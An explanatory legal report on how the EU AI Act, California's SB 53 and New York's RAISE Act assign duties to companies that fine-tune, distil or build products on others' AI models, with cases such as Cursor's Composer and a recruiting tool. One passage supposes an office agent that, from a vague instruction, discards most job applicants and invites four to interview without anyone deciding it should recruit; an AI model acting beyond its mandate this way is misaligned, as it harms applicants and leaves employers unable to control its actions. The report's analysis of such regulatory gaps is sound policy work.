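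A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on a provider's duties only for its own changes, not for the base model, whereas UpDoc is responsible for its whole device. The modifier must document its changes for the authorities and for companies that build on the modified model, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of that data. A modifier from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

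The limit matters less if the base model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so a modifier that crosses the threshold must also meet the systemic-risk duties.

In its FAQ, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The law firm Mayer Brown's bulletin *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, but they do not appear to have been revised, since the Commission's publication page still dates them to 18 July 2025 and lists no later version.

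### Applying the thresholds to Composer

If a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from Kimi K2.5, Cursor supplied the other three quarters, which is three times the base model's compute. The threshold is one third of the base model's compute, so Cursor used nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's 85% is 5.7 times the remaining 15%, or 17 times the threshold.

These figures are rounded, and Cursor may not have counted compute the way the Commission does. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. It is debatable whether this includes the compute used in reinforcement learning to generate the text the model then trains on. If reinforcement learning takes ten operations per weight and token, six of them in the training step, excluding generation would remove 40% of its compute. Even if all the compute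 Cursor added had gone to reinforcement learning, the remaining 60% would be 1.8 times the base model's compute, more than five times the threshold.

Composer 2 may also have passed 10^25 FLOP. The Commission counts the compute used to train existing weights towards the total of any new model built from them. That makes Composer 2's total about four times its base model's, so it exceeds 10^25 if the base took more than 2.5 × 10^24. Moonshot reported in 2025 that it had pre-trained Kimi K2, from which it developed K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens. With 32 billion weights active per token, the formula gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for that run alone. This implies at least 1.2 × 10^25 for Composer 2 and 2 × 10^25 for Composer 2.5.

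That estimate is rough, and Composer 2 is close enough to the threshold that a different count could put it on the other side. If the estimate is right, Cursor has to notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Cursor could try to rebut the presumption by showing that Composer 2 falls short of the most advanced models, but the technical report would weaken that argument because it calls Composer 2 "a frontier-level coding model".

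### Whether a coding model is still general-purpose

None of these duties would apply if Cursor had narrowed the model so much that it was no longer general-purpose. The Commission accepts that this can happen. Its examples of models that are not general-purpose include one that only transcribes speech and one that only plays chess, even if each took 10^24 FLOP to train.

Composer 2 probably still counts as a general-purpose AI model. The Commission treats code as text, so the model meets the criterion for generating language. Unlike a transcription model, which does one thing with every input, it also answers questions in ordinary English, searches the web, writes plans, reads error logs and analyses data. Cursor started from a general model, and training on code is unlikely to have erased all the model's other abilities. The benchmark scores in Cursor's report all concern software, so they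 don't show how much of those abilities remains.

Under a generous exception for specialised models, a company could change a base model enormously and owe no model duties merely because the changes were all in one area. Specialised models can also be dangerous, since a model that is good only at code could be very good at writing malware.

### Whose model is on the EU market

Moonshot is the provider of Kimi K2.5 because publishing weights for download in the EU counts as placing a model on the market. Building a model into an app also counts, so Cursor is the provider of Composer 2, even though customers can use it only inside Cursor's products. A site's owner does not become the provider of a model that someone else uploads there, and the same reasoning should cover Fireworks, which hosts Composer 2 for Cursor.

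Keeping a model in-house may not exempt a company either. The Commission counts internal use if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies against assuming that in-house models are out of scope.

It is less clear who has modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through the laboratory's own service. The Commission decides such cases individually and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. The clinic's data firm never held the weights of the nurse-call model, so the laboratory might count as the modifier. The fine-tuning would then be another stage in the life cycle of the laboratory's own model.

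Under the guidelines, a provider's own later training never makes a new model. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 further with three times the original compute, it would only have to update its documents, but if Cursor did the same training, it would become the provider of a new model. This divides the paperwork sensibly, because Moonshot can describe its own training but not Cursor's, though the rule has little to do with how much the training changes the model.

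Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, so there will be no base model and no fraction to calculate. When several organisations develop a model together, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider. The two companies would therefore have to establish which of them is the coordinator.

### When the maker has excluded the EU

A scaffold builder can become a model's provider without training anything. Suppose the laboratory in the clinic's case supplied its model only outside the EU, and a Canadian software company built the triage assistant on it and sold the assistant to a clinic in Portugal. The Commission would treat the model as placed on the EU market when the assistant arrived there, and the laboratory would normally be the model's provider. But if the laboratory had clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, including use in products intended for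 the EU, the software company would be the provider.

Without this rule, a model could reach the EU inside a product and nobody would have to meet the duties of a model provider. The rule gives those duties to the software company that ignored the ban. It is much harsher than the rule for fine-tuners. The Commission limits a modifier's duties to its modification, but the software company has not modified the model, so it would apparently have to document the whole model, including training data it has never seen. The laboratory would have little reason to help, since it tried to stay out of the EU. The rule therefore works mostly as a deterrent, and a careful software company would pick another model.

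A licence could thus have more effect on who counts as the provider than a large training run. Cursor became a provider after further training that used three times the base model's compute, while the Canadian company would become one by overlooking a sentence in its contract.

### What the one-third rule misses

Suppose five companies improve a model in turn, and each adds 30% of the compute behind the version it received. The final model has taken 1.3^5, or about 3.7, times the compute of the original, so 73% of its compute came from the five modifiers. Cursor contributed about the same share of Composer 2's compute, yet none of the five companies would be a provider under the criterion, because none added one third.

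The guidelines contain no rule for adding successive modifications together, but they count inherited compute towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the first model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the fourth company's version reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and presumably poses systemic risk, but the fourth company has added only 30% and so does not count as its provider. The Commission could still decide that the fourth company changed the model significantly, because one third is only an indicative criterion. The company couldn't tell from the guidelines whether to expect this.

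Repeated changes by one company raise the same problem. Cursor trains Composer on its customers' interactions and releases improved versions several times a day. Each update presumably uses very little compute compared with the base model's training, so only the total could reach a third. For a modifier that works this way but has not yet reached the threshold, the only sensible reading is to add up its updates, and the Commission should say so.

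Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, keeps compute out of the count in a different way. The Commission counts the compute used to generate non-public training data, but not the compute used to train the parent model. A company could use a parent trained with 10^26 FLOP to train a student that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP in all. The company would be the student's provider because it developed that model. But the student would stay under the 10^25 threshold however much of the parent's ability it acquired, so the company would have no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated the model individually.

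The rule also misses changes that matter but take little compute, such as undoing a model's safety training. The Commission argues that a large modification can alter systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. That suggests the original provider should foresee the effects of small modifications, which is fair if its model has systemic risk, because it already has to assess and reduce such risks. But if someone removes the safety training from a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, usually nobody has a duty to assess the result.

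Finally, the modifier may not know how much compute the base model took, and so be unable to calculate one third of it. Providers must document their compute for the authorities, but the Commission's FAQ does not list it among the information they must give companies that build on the model. Most providers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to prepare documentation for either group. If a base model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the true threshold is about 1.7 × 10^24, but the fallback for a modifier that can't estimate it is 3.3 × 10^22, which is 50 times lower. A modifier whose compute falls between the two figures can therefore become a provider only because the laboratory didn't disclose the base model's compute. The nurse-call fine-tune would still not make its developer a provider, because its compute is below even the lower figure by a factor of 370.

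Oddly, when the original model's training compute is unknown, a company that adds 10^24 FLOP of training becomes a provider under the fallback figures if the original is an ordinary model, but not if it is a systemic-risk model.

### Other ways to recognise a new model

*The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, 2025) proposes keeping a compute threshold but combining it with consequence scanning, in which a company works through the likely effects of a change, including unintended ones, to see whether it creates or increases a risk. Under this test, the data firm would have to ask what happens to patients who don't write in English, however little compute the nurse-call fine-tune took, and that might have protected the woman with chest pain.

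The weakness of this test is that modifiers assess their own changes. A company that expects new duties if it finds a risk has a reason not to look hard, and a regulator would struggle to check the scans of thousands of small fine-tuners. Two honest companies could also reach different answers about the same change.

In 2025 the EU's Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published a framework that treats a modified model as new if its behaviour differs enough from the original's. This test is closer to the Commission's underlying question of whether the model has changed significantly. It would count a model as new if a small amount of fine-tuning had removed its refusals, but not if a large training run had barely changed its behaviour.

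Composer 2 shows why such a test is hard to apply. Its gain over Kimi K2.5 ranges from under one point to 25 points depending on the benchmark and scaffold, so whoever chose them would strongly influence the result. Average scores can also hide a change. Two models that each answer 70% of questions correctly could disagree on up to 60% of them, if they never miss the same question. A fair comparison would have to check each question separately, with repeated runs.

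The main argument for a simple compute threshold is that a company can calculate its compute before it starts training. It can test the model's behaviour only afterwards, when it has already spent the money. The Commission wanted conditions that many companies could check easily, and it accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. It concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability and says it may change its approach. If the model doesn't pose systemic risk, crossing the threshold brings little more than paperwork about the modification, so a rough number is probably good enough.

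Compute is a worse guide to how dangerous a change is. The Commission could keep the one-third rule for documentation and add a short list of changes that make the developer a new provider regardless of how much compute they use, starting with the deliberate removal of safety training. It could do this by revising the guidelines, because its general test already covers changes in systemic risk. The Act handles changes of purpose separately, through its rules on high-risk systems.

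### Enforcement since August 2026

Duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). It can now demand information, evaluate models, order changes and withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

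The AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models.

Composer 2 came out after August 2025, so Cursor does not have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, as providers of older models do. If Cursor is the provider, it must already publish a summary of the data it added. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, in *The Batch*, lists the additional training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed.

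## A recruiting tool built on a chat model: when a new use makes a new provider in the EU

Cursor became a model provider by using a great deal of compute. A company can also take on a provider's duties in the EU without training anything, if it puts someone else's AI system to a use that the AI Act treats as high-risk. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members are regulators, companies and universities, gives an example in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A firm licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool uses an API (an interface that lets one program call another) to send the chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prompt written by the firm. It returns a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. The firm hasn't changed the model's weights, but it is now the provider of a high-risk AI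 system.

### Three ways to become the provider

The Act classes AI systems as high-risk in two ways. The first covers products, and safety components of products, that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and must be assessed by an independent body. The second covers specific uses listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas including education, law enforcement and employment. Screening and ranking job applicants is one of those uses.

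The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document the system, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make the system suitably accurate and robust. The provider must also assess the system against these requirements before sale and register it in an EU database. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Paul and Nandy 2026, *Governance-as-Code*).

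The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, from the Commission's online edition of the Act, gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Under it, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system in any of three ways.

| What the third party does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market | A consultancy sells a vendor's CV-ranking tool under its own brand |
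| Makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which stays high-risk | A retailer adds video analysis of candidates to a CV-ranking tool it bought |
| Changes the intended purpose of a system that was not classed as high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk | The firm turns the chat system into a recruiting tool |

In the first case, the two companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently. Under a separate rule, a manufacturer that sells a high-risk safety component with its product under its own name counts as the provider of that component.

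The new provider takes on all of a provider's duties, and the company that first sold the system stops being the provider of that specific system. This shifts much more responsibility than the Commission's guidelines on models, under which Cursor would be responsible only for its own changes. The recruiting firm has to show that the whole tool ranks people accurately and fairly, although it wrote only a prompt and some code. The chat company remains the provider of the ordinary chat system, and if it trained the underlying model, it still has a model provider's duties.

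### What the chat company still owes

The chat company is no longer responsible for the recruiting tool, but it has to help the firm that is. It must cooperate closely, supply the necessary information and give the technical access that the firm can reasonably expect. The 2026 amendments specify that, where relevant, the chat company must provide enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell the firm about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted access for purposes such as testing. If the chat company knows that its system tends to favour whichever CV comes first in a batch, it has to tell the firm. The Act still protects the chat company's trade secrets.

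The first provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A firm that built the recruiting tool anyway would presumably still become its provider, but without any right to assistance. Read literally, the exemption cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that ends the first provider's role, but the rest of its wording makes plain that the drafters meant to cancel only the duty to help.

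Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, a company that presents its system as useful for almost anything must consistently exclude high-risk uses. Otherwise the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes the general system itself high-risk. A ban in the terms of service won't be enough if the company's examples or sales material promote the banned use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and notes that many general-purpose AI providers explicitly mention recruitment and HR in their marketing.

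Changing a system's purpose makes a company the provider only if the system was not already classed as high-risk. Oddly, this means that under the draft, if the chat company's advertising has already made its system high-risk, the recruiting firm would become the provider only by selling the tool under its own name or substantially modifying the system. Most firms do sell under their own name, so they would usually still become the provider, but the chat company would now also owe the full high-risk duties for its own product. The chat company can avoid both burdens by clearly excluding high-risk uses in everything it publishes. It is sensible to ask this of a company that sells to recruiters, though it may also lead cautious companies to refuse recruiters altogether.

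### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25 also covers anyone who supplies a part of a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider will get to help it meet its duties. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts.

The 2026 amendments added AI models to the things supplied that the paragraph names. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) had reported in March that European Parliament officials wanted to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable. The addition of models matters to a firm that rents a bare model and builds its own recruiting system around it. That firm is the provider because it developed the system. No earlier system exists whose provider has to cooperate,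 so the firm's claim to help from the laboratory depends on the written agreement.

Suppliers who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The volunteers behind a free program that extracts text from CVs need not sign anything with the recruiting firm. Moonshot AI, which publishes its Kimi models for download, is not exempt. This is in tension with the rules for model providers, which excuse the providers of most open-source models without systemic risk from preparing documentation. A firm can also download weights without contacting their developer, so it is unclear when the two would negotiate.

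The paragraph on suppliers lacks the exemption that the chat company gets by properly ruling out high-risk uses. CERRE considers it unclear whether such a company may still owe assistance when someone builds its system into a high-risk one. The Commission should settle this by treating the exclusion as valid under both paragraphs, because a supplier can hardly negotiate help for a use it has forbidden.

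Longer chains make agreements difficult. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, a general system that uses an OpenAI model. A recruiting firm that builds on such a system has a contract with the system's provider, which may not have full information about the model. Many firms get models through a cloud company and have no contract with the laboratory. An agent may also use a search engine or another web service while it runs, and that service's owner may not know that a high-risk system is using it. Such services are often free but rarely open-source, so the exemption doesn't cover them.

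CERRE proposes in *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that companies should share information through their existing contracts. They would publish some of it, exchange some in confidence and give the most sensitive material only to regulators. The recruiting firm would then not have to track down every supplier, but a cloud company could pass on only what the laboratory had told it.

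### When the duties start

The amendments to Article 25 are part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the Act that received the Council's final approval in late June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The package also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

| Kind of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
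|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. High-risk systems on sale before a cut-off date generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, so an upgrade could matter even more for an older recruiting tool than for a new one.

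### Staff who compare candidates with a general assistant

In a variant of CERRE's case, a company licenses the chat system as an assistant for all its employees, including those in HR, and nobody builds a recruiting tool. The HR staff still screen and rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and interview transcripts, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills, experience and degrees. CERRE finds it unclear whether this makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system.

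The employer can't rely on a person making the final choice to keep the tool out of the high-risk category. The law firm Arthur Cox, summarising the Commission's draft guidelines, writes that human involvement has no effect on the classification. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a tool may be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance. The Act does let a provider treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it is intended only for a preparatory task and poses no significant risk of harm. Summarising one CV might qualify. A table that compares 40 applicants and marks the strongest looks much more like evaluation, whatever the recruiter does with it afterwards. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that these exceptions could be narrower than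 many providers expect.

CERRE worries that a low threshold would turn very many employers into providers. It gives a similar example from education, where university teachers use the assistant to write exam questions and model answers but mark the students' work themselves. A rejected applicant could reply that a bad comparison does just as much harm whether it comes from an assistant or a purpose-built tool. Both points are fair, but an employer that can't inspect the chat system can't assess its conformity. It could much more easily tell HR staff not to use the assistant to compare candidates, or buy a tool whose vendor has done the assessment. The guidelines should at least specify whether an employer becomes a provider when one recruiter uses the assistant this way without permission.

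### A vendor who swaps the model

The next case depends on the meaning of "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The idea comes from EU product safety law. CERRE's rule of thumb there is that a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and so calls for new protective measures.

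In CERRE's example, a retailer buys a tool that has passed its assessment for use in ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The table lists several later changes and their likely outcomes, as far as anyone can predict them.

| Change | Who makes it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The tool also judges existing staff for promotion, using their reviews and attendance records, and analyses videos of candidates | Retailer | Substantial, so the retailer becomes the provider |
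| The tool ranks applicants for every job the retailer advertises | Retailer | Unclear, because the listed use is the same but more people are affected |
| The retailer retrains the tool on the past year's applications | Retailer | Probably routine if the first assessment planned for it, though results may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings | Retailer | Unclear, because the risk may change although the code and data have not |
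| The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy | Vendor | Depends on whether the first assessment planned for it |

In the last row, the vendor is already the provider, so the only question is whether it must assess the tool again. A vendor that covers more kinds of change in its first assessment will face fewer repeat assessments. It could cover future models with a plan of agreed tests, like the FDA's change control plans. Even after a substantial modification, the Commission's general guide to product rules does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect.

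If the laboratory updates a hosted model without the vendor doing anything, a literal reading of Article 25 might treat the laboratory as a third party that has substantially modified a high-risk system. The laboratory would then become the provider of a recruiting tool it has never seen, which the drafters surely didn't intend. It would be more sensible to treat the vendor as having made the change, since it chose a supplier that can alter the product, and to require notice of updates in the written agreement.

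Some changes may escape the rule because nobody thinks of them as changes to the AI. Paul and Nandy describe a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness using a document library. Three weeks after its assessment, the operator rebuilds the library's search index, and the chatbot's rate of invented answers rises from 4% to 9%. They argue that this would not trigger a new assessment because the weights are the same. That seems doubtful, since the Act's definition doesn't mention weights, and an error rate that more than doubles could well affect compliance with the accuracy requirement. CERRE lists new data sources, tools, prompts and scaffolding among the changes that may count. But Paul and Nandy are right about the practical danger, because an operator that believes only a new model matters won't measure the error rate again.

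### An agent that starts screening on its own

Suppose the chat company gives its assistant the ability to plan, use other software and work through long tasks. An employer connects the assistant to its email, calendar and personnel files. A manager asks it to "sort out the vacancy in accounts", and it reads the applications, discards most of them and invites four people to interview. Neither the employer nor the chat company had decided that the assistant should be used for recruitment.

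CERRE concludes that the rule on changed purposes is poorly suited to this case, because the high-risk purpose comes from the system's own behaviour and not from anyone's decision to deploy it that way. CERRE (2025) had already made the broader point that agents fit neither of the Act's main categories and that much of their risk depends on how people deploy them. *Regulating AI Agents* similarly argues that the Act assumes stable systems with clear boundaries and separate roles for the companies involved. The Commission says, in answers from the AI Act Service Desk, that the existing definitions of systems and models are sufficient to cover agents, although it calls its thinking preliminary.

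The draft guidelines would solve part of the problem. If the chat company markets an agent for general office work and does not exclude recruitment, the Commission would count recruitment as an intended purpose whenever it is feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The chat company would then be the provider of a high-risk system even before the agent read any CVs. If the company had excluded recruitment everywhere, it would be harder to say who is responsible. The manager who gave the vague instruction hardly meant to change the agent's purpose, but the employer gave the agent access to the applications and could have withheld it. An exclusion for an agent should probably count only if the chat company builds in a technical barrier, such as asking for confirmation before the agent rejects an applicant. CERRE has asked the Commission to say whether technical safeguards are necessary and how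 strong they must be.

### Four linked systems in a hospital

The recruiting cases involve one product, but in another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications within 30 days of surgery. System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, with more cautious doses for patients whom System A rates as high-risk. System C monitors vital signs on the ward and alerts staff sooner for high-risk patients, with looser limits for low-risk patients so that staff don't tire of false alarms. System D uses System C's output to help allocate beds and decide on discharges.

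The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on newer data from more patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the update can cause problems in System C. For example, using invented figures, suppose System A treats anyone above 5% as high-risk. It used to estimate an 80-year-old woman's risk at 6%, and now estimates it, more accurately, at 4%. System C therefore moves her to the looser limits. Its vendor had tested those limits on patients whom the old System A rated as low-risk, and few of them were over 80. The ward may learn later than before that she is deteriorating, although nobody has changed System C.

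Nobody has clearly broken a rule. The first vendor improved its product as planned, the other vendors changed nothing, and the hospital only connected products that had each passed an assessment. The Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, so System C's vendor might eventually notice more late alerts. The written agreement for suppliers may not help, because the hospital made the connection and the vendors may have no contract with each other. CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies should notify each other of modifications.

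According to Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft treats several linked systems as one system for classification if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. On that view, the hospital might count as the provider of the combined system, and the update to System A might be an unplanned change to it. This would make one party responsible for the whole, but few hospitals could assess four vendors' software together, and some would choose not to link the systems. A duty to give notice would be less of a burden. System A's vendor would tell the hospital before the update, the hospital would tell the other vendors, and System C's vendor would test its limits against the new scores. Unlike the FDA's rule on sharing injury reports for combination products, this duty would apply before anyone was hurt.

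### Better scaffolds for the same purpose

A scaffold builder can make a product far more capable without triggering any of these rules. A company that sells a programming agent built on a rented model might add a memory, a way to run tests and a routine that tries several solutions and keeps the best. Such changes can improve results as much as a new model does, as the CORE-Bench scores showed. They might also make the agent much better at finding security holes in other people's software.

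The company still sells a programming tool, which is not an Annex III use, so it hasn't changed the purpose. The rule on substantial modifications applies only to systems that are already high-risk. The one-third rule for models is based on training compute, and the company has used none. It remains the provider of an ordinary AI system with few duties, and no law requires it to check what else the agent can now do. The gap is smaller for high-risk systems, since a scaffold that affected compliance could be a substantial modification.

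One reply is that the laboratory should have foreseen this. If its model has systemic risk, it must assess and reduce that risk, and a sensible assessment would consider what others will build around the model. The Commission accepts this reasoning. Its AI Act Service Desk says that the risk duties cover a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents, and cites several passages of the Code of Practice, which model providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply.

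The Code supports the reply. Signatories are expected to test a model with scaffolding and tools like those it will have in use, taking into account their own planned products and known products built on similar models. They must also try to get as much out of the model as a realistic malicious user could. Testing only the bare model would not meet this standard.

This reply has limits, because the laboratory can test only scaffolds that it knows about or can imagine. A company may invent a better one a month after the model's release, and it has no general duty to tell the laboratory. The Code's safety rules also apply only to models with systemic risk. The Commission can place a smaller model in that category partly because of its autonomy or use of tools, but it has to notice the model first. And because these rules concern large-scale dangers, the laboratory's duties are a reasonable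 safeguard against a scaffold that helps someone attack a power grid, but would do little about most other harms, such as a scaffold that makes a general assistant more persuasive and more often wrong.

### The guidelines that have not arrived

The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced that the Commission would produce guidance on a broad range of practical issues that year. According to a footnote in the May draft on classification, separate guidelines on Article 25 are in preparation and will explain the three ways of becoming a provider with examples. They do not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

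CERRE has proposed that they contain criteria for deciding when a change affects compliance, along with lists of changes that do and do not count. The Commission has a model for this in its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products and defines substantial modification in a very similar way. In the draft of that guidance, the Commission asked whether a software update creates risks that the manufacturer hadn't anticipated, and worked through examples of updates that would and would not qualify.

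CERRE would keep routine updates out of the regime so that companies don't delay improvements for fear of a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave its project support or input, and companies like these would benefit from a high threshold. But CERRE also suggests a periodic review of whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, which would go against these companies' interests. The one-third rule for models has no such provision. The review would add some work for vendors, but it is probably the only way to catch a recruiting tool that changes a little every week.

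Even final guidelines would not bind the courts. The duties for recruiting tools start in December 2027, but a vendor preparing its first assessment has to decide now which future changes to include, without knowing how much the Commission will let it cover in advance.

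## California's and New York's frontier AI laws: duties for whoever trained the model

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover the most powerful AI models, place their duties on the company that did the main training. Companies that later adapt its model usually have no duties under these laws. California's legislature earlier passed SB 1047, which included an express rule for modified models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The EU's rules, by contrast, can make a fine-tuner or a recruiting firm the provider of something that another company built.

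### Who counts as a frontier developer

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, a general range of outputs and the ability to adapt to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

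A frontier developer must have trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the 10^26 FLOP threshold. A laboratory that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and then 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total, so it can't avoid the Act by treating the second stage as a separate project.

The better reading of the definition counts only the compute that a party itself used. Because the 10^26 specification counts the original run, the definition could also be read to attribute that run's compute to anyone who trains a frontier model a little further. But that reading would make a hobbyist who fine-tuned such a model over a weekend a frontier developer, which fits badly with the words "the person has used" and with the legislature's stated aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier.

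The Act defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer whose annual revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a short report with each new or substantially modified model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
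| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against staff who report catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

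The last row means that a start-up with $200 million in revenue could train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, publish no report and face no penalty under the Act's penalty clause.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few dangers, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A triage assistant that misses one patient's heart attack falls far outside this definition, even if its base model is a frontier model.

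### New York's amendments and the threat of a federal law

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. That version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

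The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced this test with California's $500 million revenue test. According to an article on Mondaq, the first version also counted some models distilled from a frontier model as frontier models themselves if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended definitions, in the text published by the New York State Senate, match California's almost word for word and contain no reference to distillation.

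The two laws differ in other ways. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and its maximum penalty, again only for large developers, rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Its law exempts universities' academic research and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of its costs. The Act preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible for a catastrophe. A laboratory could use this provision to blame a fine-tuner, even though the Act places no duty on the fine-tuner.

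Illinois has since passed a frontier law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Congress could displace all of these laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law that preempts it. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that in June 2026 two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The draft would also create a federal requirement that large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. In September, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.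 News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to act before the November elections, and neither proposal appears to have become law by early December.

### SB 1047's rule for modified models

SB 1047 would have applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer.

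Below those thresholds, the result was a "covered model derivative", which remained the original developer's responsibility. In the July version of the bill, derivatives also included copies changed after training by means other than fine-tuning (Foley & Lardner, 2024). The bill barred a developer from releasing a covered model or a derivative if there was an unreasonable risk that it could cause or enable a critical harm. Before publishing weights, a laboratory would therefore have had to consider how others might modify them.

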